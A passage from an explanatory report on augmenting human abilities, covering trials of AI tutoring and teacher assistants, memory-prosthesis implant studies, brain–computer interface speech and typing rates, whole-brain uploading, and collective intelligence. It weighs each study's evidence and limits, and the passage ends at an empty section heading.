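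An AI tutor can also respond to mistakes without waiting for a question. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a "mastery" rule that required pupils to get three answers in a row right. The rule alone did not improve scores on a later test. Combining it with AI help gave the most encouraging results, but they were only marginally significant and came mainly from material the pupils had practised.

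Human supervision gets people to use AI tools, but doesn't guarantee that they learn. In two American trials of an AI reading tutor, schools expected pupils to use it for two half-hour sessions a week, but LA School Report notes that they used it for about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. Use rose when Robinson and colleagues added human helpers in one part of the experiment, but Oreopoulos and Low report that achievement did not rise. There may have been too little human help, or too few extra minutes, to make a difference.

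Teachers can offload work to AI too. A trial of 193 teachers in Turkey randomly gave some of them an AI assistant, which they used mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students found the classes less interesting and enjoyable, according to The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. Average exam results did not change, but they fell among students whose teachers had been getting weaker results before the trial. The researchers suspect that stronger teachers rewrote the AI's drafts and weaker ones used them unchanged, though they did not observe any lessons.

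These designs partly resemble the earlier experiments on offloading, in which people who had to look things up still remembered them if they tried to. But few of the trials compare one feature at a time, so it is hard to say which features matter. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers reviewed 52 randomised and similar studies and found that using AI for explanations or practice generally worked better than using it to complete work, though neither use gave consistently positive results. Only 10 of the 52 studies involved American schools. The group's database held 1,686 papers on AI in education, most of which did not test the effect of anything.

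### What nobody has measured yet

Most of these studies follow people for minutes, weeks or a term. Even the two-year trial in Tennessee can't show the effect of prolonged dependence on AI, because its pupils hardly used the tutor. Few studies test people a week after a lesson, and the gains that last tend to shrink. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, for example, a group with AI access kept only part of its advantage after a week.

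Nobody has followed children into adulthood after they learned to write or calculate with AI from the start. Nor has anyone shown whether skills lost through disuse return quickly with practice, as they often do for people who go back to a language or an instrument. If they do, a surgeon or programmer could maintain their skills with occasional sessions without AI. If they don't, organisations would need to protect the skills continuously and decide how many people should keep them.

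A long trial would also need people who don't use AI, who are getting harder to find. In Maryland, students in the comparison group were free to use ChatGPT, and the Turkish teachers without the assistant could use other AI tools. Such trials compare one kind of access to AI with another. The longer researchers wait, the more of the remaining non-users will be people who chose to avoid AI, and they may differ from others in ways that affect how they learn.

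## Can an implant improve human memory?

Implants have modestly improved memory in some people with severe epilepsy, in tests that lasted from less than a minute to a little over an hour. Other patients gained nothing or did worse, and nobody has shown a gain in healthy people.

A memory prosthesis is an implant meant to change memory itself, unlike the aids described earlier, which keep a record outside the head. Electrodes record brain activity while a person is learning something, a computer analyses the recording, and electrodes then deliver small currents intended to help the brain store the information. Researchers have mostly tested this on people whose seizures continue despite medication. Surgeons place electrodes in these patients' brains to find where the seizures begin, and the patients can volunteer for memory experiments while the electrodes are in place.

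### Predicting what someone will forget

The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain, creates new long-term memories of events. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) gives the example of remembering where you parked your car today, as distinct from long-held knowledge such as what you learned at school. Damage to the hippocampus can permanently destroy the ability to form new memories of events, according to *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling*.

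Whether people remember something depends partly on what their brains are doing while they learn it. Researchers can study this by recording brain activity as someone learns a series of items, then comparing the recordings for items the person later remembered and forgot. In *Hippocampal gamma predicts associative memory performance*, eight patients saw faces paired with professions and later tried to name the profession that went with each face. Fast electrical activity in the hippocampus during learning, known as gamma activity, predicted how well they did. Three of the patients had a permanent implant that treats epilepsy, and testing spanned several months, so a device that people already live with can record this signal.

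### Why steady stimulation often does harm

In open-loop stimulation, the simplest way to stimulate the brain, a device delivers a pre-set current regardless of what the brain is doing. Results from stimulating the hippocampus, seemingly the obvious target, have been inconsistent and often bad. Cutsuridis (2019), in *Memory Prosthesis*, reviews two studies that used 50 pulses a second while patients were learning. In one, stimulating the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus, improved spatial memory, but stimulating the hippocampus had no effect. In the other, stimulating either area disrupted both spatial and verbal memory. Cutsuridis attributes such conflicts to differences in patients, electrode positions, settings and tests.

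One likely reason for the harm is that the hippocampus stores information through which cells fire and when. A large electrode drives all the cells around it in the same rhythm, which can mask this pattern. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (Mo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 148 patients in which fast activity in the hippocampus and the neighbouring amygdala rose when patients successfully stored emotional material. Stimulation at 50 pulses a second reduced this activity and worsened memory.

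Timing also matters. Michael Kahana, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who led one of the main research programmes, told Remaly that stimulating the brain while it was working well was likely to make memory worse. An open-loop device inevitably stimulates at such moments some of the time.

Stimulating the pathways around the hippocampus has not solved the problem either. Mo and colleagues report that stimulating the fornix, a bundle of fibres that carries signals out of the hippocampus, failed to meet the main goal of a trial in 42 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. Patients aged 65 or over may have benefited, but that subgroup result would need to be confirmed in another trial.

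### Waiting for a lapse

In closed-loop stimulation, a device stimulates the brain in response to what it detects there at that moment. *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018) describes its use on 25 patients learning lists of words. Each list had 12 common nouns, which appeared one at a time for 1.6 seconds each. Patients then did 20 seconds of arithmetic, so that they couldn't repeat the last few words to themselves, and had 30 seconds to recall as many words as possible.

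In the first stage, the researchers only recorded. Each patient completed at least three sessions of 25 lists, and for every word the researchers measured the strength of the brain's electrical activity at eight frequencies at each recording site. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that turns many measurements into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

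Each x is the strength of activity at one frequency and one site, and the weights w and the constant b are chosen to separate the words this patient later recalled from those they forgot. A patient with 100 recording sites would have 800 measurements per word, and three sessions supply only 900 words, so a model with no limit on its weights could fit chance patterns in the data. The researchers therefore penalised large weights. They also made recalled and forgotten words count equally as groups in the fitting, although patients forgot most words. A p of 0.5 therefore marks the middle of the range between good and poor learning states, not an even chance of recall.

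In the second stage, the computer calculated p about 1.4 seconds after each word appeared. If p was below 0.5, it delivered half a second of current, usually to the lateral temporal cortex, on the outer side of the brain near the ear. This happened for about half the words. On a randomly chosen half of the lists, the computer calculated p but delivered no current, so the researchers could compare stimulated words with words that would have triggered stimulation.

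Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex made patients 15 percent more likely to recall a word than to recall a matched word without stimulation. If stimulation had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about one time in 50. Recall was slightly lower with stimulation elsewhere, including in the hippocampus, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The predictions were not very accurate. The model scored a word that a patient later recalled above one they forgot 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Much of the stimulation must therefore have come when the patient was already learning well. A more accurate model might produce larger gains, if the benefit depends on stimulating at the right moment.

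### Was it the timing?

Five years later, in *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues (2023) from the same research programme analysed 47 patients, 14 of whom had also been in an earlier study. In 34 patients, the classifier worked as intended. In the other 13, someone had mislabelled the data used to fit it, so the current came at moments unrelated to how well the patient was learning. The researchers treated the mistake as a natural experiment and compared the two groups.

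Patients whose stimulation followed the classifier recalled 10.4 percent more words on stimulated lists than on unstimulated ones. In the group with random timing, recall fell by 3.4 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Testing whether timing made the difference requires comparing the two groups directly. The gap between them is 13.8 percentage points with a standard error of about 7.8, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 30 points. If timing had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time (P = 0.08), which is above the usual 5 percent threshold. The groups also consisted of different patients, who had not been randomly assigned.

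The gain is small in everyday terms. In the 2018 study, patients recalled about three of the 12 words without stimulation, so a 10 percent improvement amounts to roughly one extra word every three lists.

### Which connections carry the benefit

The electrode's position seems to matter at least as much as the timing. Ezzyat and colleagues divided the closed-loop sites into thirds by their distance from white matter, the long fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. Recall rose by 28 percent in the nearest third and by 1.5 and 0.6 percent in the other two. Current that reaches these fibres can probably influence a whole network, whereas current in the grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, tends to have local effects. Each third contained only about 13 sites, so the 28 percent figure is rough.

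Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026), a group that included some of the same researchers, tested whether the effect of stimulation depends on where the nearby fibres lead. In *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, they located 61 stimulation sites in 50 patients on a map of fibres built from brain scans of 420 healthy people. They then measured how closely the regions connected to each site matched the regions that become active when healthy people learn words. The closer the match, the more closed-loop stimulation improved recall, with a correlation of 0.58. Random stimulation showed no such relationship. Connections to the word-learning regions also accounted for about 43 percent of the benefit of stimulating near white matter.

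This could eventually help surgeons choose a site, but doctors in this study had placed the electrodes to locate seizures, and Zhang and colleagues looked for the pattern afterwards. The patients had already appeared in earlier papers, 40 of them in the 2023 one, so the study does not independently confirm that closed-loop stimulation works. The map also describes healthy brains, and years of seizures can rearrange the connections that memory depends on. The statistical model included timing, the patient's ordinary memory and the connections, but it explained only 27.5 percent of the differences between results.

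Patients with weaker memories appeared to gain much more. Closed-loop stimulation improved recall by 21.5 percent in those who started below the average and by 2.8 percent in those who started above it, though the second gain could be due to chance. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers scored the patients. They calculated each gain relative to the patient's score on unstimulated lists, and they seem to have used the same score to sort patients into weak and strong. A patient who would average 3.6 words with or without stimulation might have a bad run on the unstimulated lists and average 3. That patient would be classed as having a weak memory and would also show a 20 percent gain. Random stimulation produced no similar difference, which is evidence against this explanation, but that group was smaller. Sorting patients by a separate memory test before the experiment would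 avoid the problem.

### Writing a pattern into the hippocampus

The classifier determines only when to deliver a current, and the current is always the same. Theodore Berger and Dong Song at the University of Southern California, with Robert Hampson and Sam Deadwyler at Wake Forest, have tried the more ambitious approach of calculating what signals the hippocampus should be sending and then delivering them.

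Within the hippocampus, cells in a region called CA3 pass signals to cells in a region called CA1, which sends them on towards the rest of the brain. The researchers' model predicts when each CA1 cell will fire from the recent firing of many CA3 cells. It has many inputs and many outputs, so they call it a multi-input multi-output (MIMO) model. For each CA1 cell it calculates a total, V:

V(t) = u(t) + a(t) + noise

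Here u is the combined effect of recent signals from CA3, and a is the after-effect of the CA1 cell's last firing. The cell fires whenever V reaches a threshold. The model is non-linear, so the effect of two signals close together can be larger or smaller than twice the effect of one.

Berger, Hampson and colleagues (2011), in *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory*, tested the idea in rats that had learned to look at one option and, after a delay, choose the other. The researchers chemically blocked the connection between CA3 and CA1, recorded from CA3, and stimulated CA1 in the pattern the model predicted. According to Cutsuridis, the rats succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with the device and less than 50 percent without it.

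The result shows that an artificial link can replace a damaged one, at least for one task. Cutsuridis points out that the rats were already well trained and that the model was fixed, so it could not learn a new task as a real hippocampus would.

In the first human trial, the patients still had a working connection between the two regions, so the implant did not bypass anything. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, recorded brain activity in eight epilepsy patients while they looked at an image and, after a short delay, picked it out from several others. They fitted a model to each patient's recordings from correct trials. In a later session, they stimulated CA1 in the pattern the model predicted while the patient looked at the image.

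Performance on the short-delay task rose by 37 percent. In a second test, patients tried to recognise distinctive photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and stimulation improved their results by 35 percent. These are relative gains, so a patient who would have recognised 40 of 100 photographs without stimulation would recognise 54 with it.

Hampson described the method as writing the patient's own memory code back into the brain, but it did not insert particular memories. The model reproduced the kind of firing that accompanies successful learning and contained no information about what the patient was looking at. In a small number of patients tested with random patterns, performance stayed the same or fell, which suggests that the pattern mattered. But the trial had only eight patients, and Mo and colleagues warn that other writers have generalised too readily from small trials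 like this one. The same laboratories have since reported, in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, that the approach also helps people with a history of head impact or brain injury.

### Trying to strengthen particular memories

A prosthesis would be more useful if it could strengthen chosen memories, such as a grandchild's name or whether the stove is on. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tried a first step towards this in 14 patients. For each patient, they derived five fixed patterns, one each for animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. They delivered a pattern while the patient looked at a picture, and 15 to 75 minutes later tested whether the patient recognized the picture.

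About half of the patients did better with stimulation and half did worse. When the pattern matched the picture, nine of 67 combinations of patient and category improved significantly and five got significantly worse. When it didn't match, as when a patient saw a plant and received the pattern for buildings, seven combinations improved and nine got worse. The difference between the right pattern and the wrong one was small, and Roeder and colleagues concluded that the patterns were less specific than they had intended.

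They also calculated that the experiment had only about a 10 percent chance of detecting a real effect in any single combination, because each patient saw only six or seven pictures per category with the matching pattern. Experiments with so little power miss most real effects, and the effects they do find tend to look larger than they are.

The clearest difference was between patients with impaired memory and those with intact memory. Among patients who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, five of the six with impaired memory improved in at least one category, while none of the four with intact memory did.

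### From treatment to enhancement

Treating memory loss means bringing a damaged memory closer to normal, while enhancement means improving a healthy memory beyond normal. There is real but limited evidence that implants can treat memory loss, and much of it suggests that people with good memories would gain little. Both the word-list and the hippocampal research showed this pattern, though neither result is firmly established.

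Memory enhancement may be possible in healthy people. They too forget many of the words on a list and have lapses of attention, so a device that corrected lapses could help them. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, researchers recorded firing patterns from trained rats and delivered them to untrained ones, which then did better at the task. But the researchers already had the right pattern for that single laboratory task, and nobody has patterns for the things a person needs to remember in a day.

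People in the tests also only had to remember a word for 20 seconds or a photograph for an hour, which is little evidence that an implant would help them remember a conversation a month later. The hospital teams removed the electrodes once they had finished looking for the source of the seizures, so the experiments could not show whether a gain lasts, grows or fades as the brain adapts. An implant for enhancement would also have to be more useful than a notebook, which can record all 12 words on the list without surgery. It would need to help with things that people don't think to write down or can't stop to look up.

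Someone losing the ability to recognise their family might accept brain surgery for a modest gain, but a healthy person has much more to lose. Cutsuridis notes that a misplaced electrode can cause bleeding or seizures. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that implanting many electrodes can cause lasting inflammation and scarring, and describes memory prostheses as still largely exploratory. Mo and colleagues leave enhancement out of their review because there is no ethical consensus about it.

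The developers of these devices have mostly aimed to treat patients. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* (Ramirez-Zamora, Giordano and colleagues, 2018), a report from a 2017 expert meeting, lists mild memory impairment and Alzheimer's disease as the next targets for the hippocampal prosthesis. Alzheimer's would be a hard test because the method used in the human trial fits its model to occasions when the patient remembered correctly, and a person who rarely does so provides few examples. Kahana and his colleague Daniel Rizzuto founded Nia Therapeutics to develop an implant for memory loss. Kernel, a start-up founded in 2016 with Berger as its chief scientist, focused more on enhancement, but it soon turned to headsets that measure brain activity from outside the skull.

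People who already have a permanent implant for epilepsy could provide better evidence without extra surgery. Researchers could switch memory stimulation on and off at random for weeks at a time, without telling patients when it was on, and track missed appointments and forgotten conversations as well as how many words patients recall in tests. Including patients with good memories alongside those with poor ones would be the closest thing to a test of enhancement that doctors could justify today.

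## How closely could a brain–computer interface join human thought to AI?

The best brain–computer interfaces turn attempted speech into text at a third to half the speed of conversation, and at least one person has used an implant to instruct an AI agent. Devices can also send signals into the nervous system to restore some hearing, sight or touch, but none has transmitted an idea to the brain. A faster link might not help healthy people much, because they may already speak about as fast as they can decide what to say.

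### Nanobots and the millionfold claim

Ray Kurzweil expects a much closer connection. He predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots made from strands of DNA will swim through the brain's smallest blood vessels and connect people to the cloud (Miles, *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*). People could then receive photos directly in their heads and back up their memories. In an interview in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, Kurzweil says the most important use will be linking the top layers of the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud. He expects intelligence to expand a millionfold by 2045 (PC Gamer, *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*).

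It's unclear what a millionfold gain in intelligence would be. If the figure refers to computing power, a cloud service could supply it, but the brain would then do only a millionth of the computing. The result could be a more intelligent person or an AI with a person attached, depending on how much information passed between the brain and the cloud service.

Nobody has built such robots. The neuroscientist David Linden has objected that the spaces in the brain are too small for nanobots to move through. Nanobots that stayed inside the capillaries would avoid those spaces, but the vessel walls would separate them from the neurons. The closest existing project is at Subsense, a Californian start-up that Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026. Its users would inhale nanoparticles through the nose and wear a cap whose magnetic coils use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. The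 2030s are just over three years away; Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company is still experimenting on mice and that the cap it showed visitors was a mock-up.

A weaker claim, which doesn't need nanobots, is that a faster link would let people draw on AI almost as easily as on their own minds. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports that Musk, a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, promised in October 2026 that within a few years output through its implants would far exceed the fastest human speech or typing. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, predicts that in a couple of years people will mainly use their thoughts to talk to AI. Her new employer, Conduit, trains models on brain signals recorded without surgery. She imagines a headband detecting her confusion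 about a chart's labels and an AI agent fixing them in response.

### From attempted speech to text

The most capable interfaces today read the brain's attempts to move muscles, including those used for speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thoroughly tested one. Its user is a 45-year-old man who can no longer speak clearly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

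Surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of a man's motor cortex that controls speech. Each electrode picks up the firing of nearby neurons. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on his own can read them aloud. The software keeps recalibrating in the background because the signals drift.

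The text therefore comes partly from the man's brain and partly from the patterns of English the model has learned. This makes the output readable, but it can make mistakes look like ordinary sentences. He rated one sentence, about someone creating a video game for killer whales, only "mostly correct."

Over 19 months he used the system for more than 3,800 hours at home, with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute. The system got 53 percent of his sentences exactly right, he corrected another 13 percent, and he rated a further 26 percent mostly correct. In tests where he copied sentences from a screen, accuracy passed 99 percent when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which he found less tiring, he reached 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5 percent.

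Another design reads the user's attempts to type. Each of the ten fingers can move up, down or curl, which gives 30 possible keystrokes. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 110 characters a minute with 1.6 percent of words wrong. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences.

### How many bits get through

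Engineers compare interfaces by their information transfer rate. If a user picks one of N equally likely options and the device gets the choice right with probability P, each choice carries

B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

bits. The formula assumes that errors fall evenly on the other options. For 27 options (the alphabet and a space) and 95 percent accuracy, log₂27 is 4.75. The second term subtracts 0.07 and the third 0.45, which leaves about 4.2 bits. At one choice a second, the interface carries 4.2 bits a second. Perfect accuracy would give 4.75.

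But letters in a real message are not equally likely. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries only about one bit per letter, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. For the 30-key typing implant, the formula gives almost 9 bits a second if every keystroke is correct, while Shannon's estimate gives about 1.8.

The table uses Shannon's estimate, with five characters to a word, and ignores errors.

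| Method | Users tested | Words a minute | Errors | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech implant, daily use at home | 1 | 56 | About 8 percent of sentences rated incorrect | 4.7 |
| Speech implant, silent copying test | 1 | 50 | 3.5 percent of words | 4.1 |
| Neuralink speech implant | 1 | 75 | 5.8 percent of words | 6.3 |
| Typing implant, best result | 2 | 22 | 1.6 percent of words | 1.8 |
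| Smartphone typing | – | 36 | – | 3.0 |
| Natural conversation | – | 160 | – | 13 |

According to *«Телепатия»* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Neuralink announced its result in October 2026, and its user reached that speed within a week. The speeds for smartphones and conversation come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review that also lists two speech implants from 2023. One reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and the other reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000. Speed has therefore risen only a little in three years, while accuracy and the length of everyday use have improved much more. Neuralink's goal is 140 words a minute, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

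### Reading words that nobody tries to say

The kind of telepathy Bashkansky describes would have to read thoughts that the user does not try to express. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded from the motor cortex of four people with paralysis and found that silently imagined words produced much the same patterns as attempted ones, but weaker (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*).

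Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences while a computer decoded them in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the computer got 14 to 33 percent of the words wrong. Two participants also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, and the error rate rose to between 26 and 54 percent. The participants preferred inner speech because it took less effort, but at those error rates a listener would often lose the meaning.

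Unscripted thought was much harder to decode. As participants silently counted shapes on a screen, the decoder picked up numbers that tended to rise. When the researchers asked them to think of something like a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. Inner speech is also only one kind of thinking, and some people report having little of it.

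Even this limited ability raises a privacy problem, because a decoder trained only on attempted speech also picked up some inner speech. Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder to ignore inner speech, and built another that stays locked until the user thinks of a chosen keyword. Without a safeguard like these, an AI agent connected to the implant might act on something the user had decided not to say.

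### What the companies have built

In a 72-hour session in late October 2026, Neuralink's engineers connected one participant's implant to an agent running on Grok, the AI made by another of Musk's companies. The participant could have the agent carry out tasks on a computer and could also phone his wife in a synthetic voice. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the company gave no figures for the speed or reliability of these features. The implant links a brain directly to an AI, but it carries commands that a healthy person could speak or type, so it is most valuable to someone who can do neither.

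Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and runs trials in four countries, but no regulator has approved its implant for general use, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Paradromics, an American rival, put its first long-term implant into a woman with motor neuron disease in June. Paradromics (2026) announced that by September she was choosing her own words and talking to her grandchildren by phone. The company's chief executive, Matt Angle, calls the device a conduit between human intention and AI.

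Other companies give up some signal quality to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. Synchron threads its device through blood vessels, which is safer but mostly limits users to clicks and simple choices, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив від Neuralink*. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the brain's surface. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, plans to use ultrasound and raised $252 million in seed funding from investors including OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. In 2017, Altman guessed that people and machines would merge some time between 2025 and 2075, according to Inc. Russia.

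### Ten bits a second

The main objection to the weaker claim is that the body may not be what slows people down. In 2025 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed activities as different as typing, moving, perceiving and memorising, and found that people do all of them at roughly 10 bits a second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that this figure measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard the person presses it doesn't.

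By contrast, *Discrete scaling and criticality in a chain of adaptive excitable integrators* (2022) puts the information the senses send to the brain at about 10 million bits a second. On these figures, deliberate choices carry about one bit for every million the senses send.

The low output makes sense if the brain decides slowly and leaves the details of movement to the body. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn. Each turn takes dozens of precise adjustments of grip, muscle and joint, but trained reflexes, the spinal cord and the shape of the cube handle these. An interface that bypassed the fingers would save the effort of turning the cube, but the solver would not choose the next turn any sooner.

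If the estimate is right, a healthy person in conversation already communicates at the limit, and a perfect interface would be about four times as fast as typing on a phone but no faster than talking. Zheng and Meister joke that typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might eventually match a phone call.

Results from cursor implants fit this picture. Able-bodied people move a mouse at 8 to 10 bits a second, and several Neuralink users have reached that range. Noland Arbaugh, the first of them, reached 9.51 a little over four months after his surgery, when only 15 percent of his electrodes were working, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. The number of electrodes was therefore probably not the main limit. However, cursor speed also depends on other factors, such as how long the user takes to see where the target is, so these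 results are weak evidence about how fast people think.

Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports a benchmark of more than 200 bits a second, about 20 times the supposed human limit. The test ran for ten months after implantation, and the company's first long-term human user received her implant only in June 2026, so the figure can't come from a person communicating. It measures the device's capacity, which may be far more than anyone could use to communicate.

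### Could a faster link still help?

Zheng and Meister surveyed only behaviour expressed through the body, so their figure doesn't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head. Jiang accepts that only experiments can settle this, but thinks a stream many times faster is unlikely. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their main rhythms run at nearly the same speeds, perhaps because their muscles do too. A brain that evolved to control a body may have no extra speed for an interface to use. This evidence is suggestive, but brain rhythms don't measure how fast ideas form.

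Even if the signal for an intended word carries only a few bits of information, extra electrodes help because that signal is spread thinly across many noisy neurons, and recording from more of them makes decoding more accurate. This is a good reason to build better implants for people who can't speak, but it gives healthy people little reason to want one.

A brain–computer interface could accomplish a lot with only a few bits if the AI receiving them already knew the context. Ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024. An agent that knew a user's project, habits and unfinished work could turn a ten-bit hint into a day's programming. But most of that gain comes from what the agent knows, and the user could give the same hint with a keyboard.

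An interface could go further by guessing requests before the user has put them into words, as Bashkansky's imagined headband does, sending each one automatically. But the brain prepares many words and actions that it then drops. Jiang argues that a decoded thought becomes communication only when its owner has selected and confirmed it. The more possible requests an interface reads, the more the user has to approve, so checking could take up the time saved on typing. Users could let the agent act without approval on anything easy to undo, such as changing a chart, and confirm only the rest.

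### Sending signals into the brain

People already take in information quickly through their senses. Someone reading 240 words a minute takes in about 20 bits of text a second by Shannon's measure, faster than people usually speak. In his 1993 paper, Vinge estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry far more, about a million bits a second. A screen reaches the same nerve without surgery, but readers still have to stop and think.

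Vinge thought that even 100 bits a second would greatly help people who, after a stroke, could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. That is about ten times the rate at which Zheng and Meister think anyone produces information. He also saw that the optic nerve would be hard to use, because engineers would need to understand the fine structure of vision and place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a new channel to those the brain already has would be much harder. Vinge warned that implanting a grid of receivers in an adult brain would not be enough, and suggested testing in animal embryos whether a brain could learn to use a grid that was present as it formed.

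The most successful devices so far replace a channel the brain already had. A cochlear implant splits sound into frequency bands and sends pulses for each band through a different electrode to the auditory nerve. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* that more than a million people have benefited from one, though users still struggle with music and noisy rooms.

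Implants that stimulate the brain itself deliver much less. A review of neural implants by He and colleagues describes a device in the visual cortex that produced spots of light, which a blind volunteer could recognise as letters such as "I", "L" and "C". Another team switched electrodes on in quick succession, so that the spots seemed to trace a "Z" or a "W". Stimulating the brain area that handles touch has let people feel edges and simple shapes. With 1,024 electrodes in monkeys' visual cortex, researchers conveyed the direction of a movement correctly 70 to 80 percent of the time.

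Each of these devices relies on a known map, in which neighbouring patches of cortex correspond to neighbouring points in the visual field or on the skin. Researchers have no comparable map for the meaning of a sentence or the steps of a proof, and no memory implant has yet inserted a chosen memory. A skill would be harder to transfer than a picture. Jiang points out that one pianist's pattern of brain activity would help another only if it matched the second pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up practice without replacing it. It is not known whether an implant could deliver plain facts, but a person can already read one in a second or two.

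### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Kurzweil expects people eventually to move their minds into computers gradually, as implants take over more of the brain's work. David Chalmers asks whether they would survive this. He imagines replacing 1 percent of a person's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job, so that nothing biological remains after 100 months. If the person survives each replacement, the person at the end must be the one who started. A critic can answer that small changes add up, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time. Copying a whole brain at once raises a stronger doubt, because the original could live on beside the copy, and they can't both be the same person. Both procedures are still far off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, and they have simulated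 some of its circuits. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines how strongly each connection acts. Kurzweil has forecast that the technology for uploading a person will exist by 2040, but as of December 2026 nobody has emulated the whole brain of any mammal.

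## What would it mean to augment the human species?

AI could augment the human species by helping many people individually, by helping groups solve problems together, by adding to what humanity collectively knows, or by joining people and machines into one superhuman mind. Individual help is already well under way. Helping groups and adding to collective knowledge are harder than they seem, because AI tends to make people's work more alike and can produce results faster than people can learn them. Nobody has joined people and machines into a superhuman mind.

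### Four kinds of augmentation

More than a billion people use AI, and many do better work with it. But if their gains overlap, the species gains less than the sum of the individual gains. If a hundred founders each ask a chatbot for a business idea and all get the same good one, each may be better off, but together they have one idea instead of dozens.

A group gains from working together when it solves a problem that none of its members could solve alone. In his 1993 paper, Vinge proposed software that would let a team work as a "combination organism", drawing on each member's expertise without letting egos interfere. He did not recommend it for politics, where he thought it would only enforce the power of whoever made the rules. Adding AI to a group doesn't reliably help. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which the results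 of human–AI collaboration varied widely, depending on the relative strengths of the people and the AI and on how they combined their work.

The common store of knowledge, kept in books, databases and skilled people, can grow even if no individual knows more than before.

The last possibility is Vinge's network that "wakes up" together with its users. He thought the Internet might bring on a singularity before any of his other proposals did. His evidence was USENET, an early system of discussion groups, whose users helped one another keep complicated computers running. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has developed a similar idea, the "global brain", in which people, computers and the links between them work as a nervous system for the planet.

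Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) also describe society as a super-organism in *A World of Views*, and think its character depends more on how its members interact than on whether they are people or machines. They trace the growth of its intelligence back about 2.5 million years, to the first toolmakers. Farming, for example, let people settle, which created problems of storage, trade and weather forecasting. Solving those problems let the settlements expand. This account fits almost any period of progress, so we can't use it to determine when a network has become a mind.

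Bostrom's test is stricter. He denied that the scientific community is an intellect partly because nobody can hold a conversation with it. People can now have something close to that conversation with a language model trained on the community's papers, but the scientists who wrote the papers never receive the question. To count as one mind, a network would have to take in the question and work on it as a whole.

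### How culture accumulates

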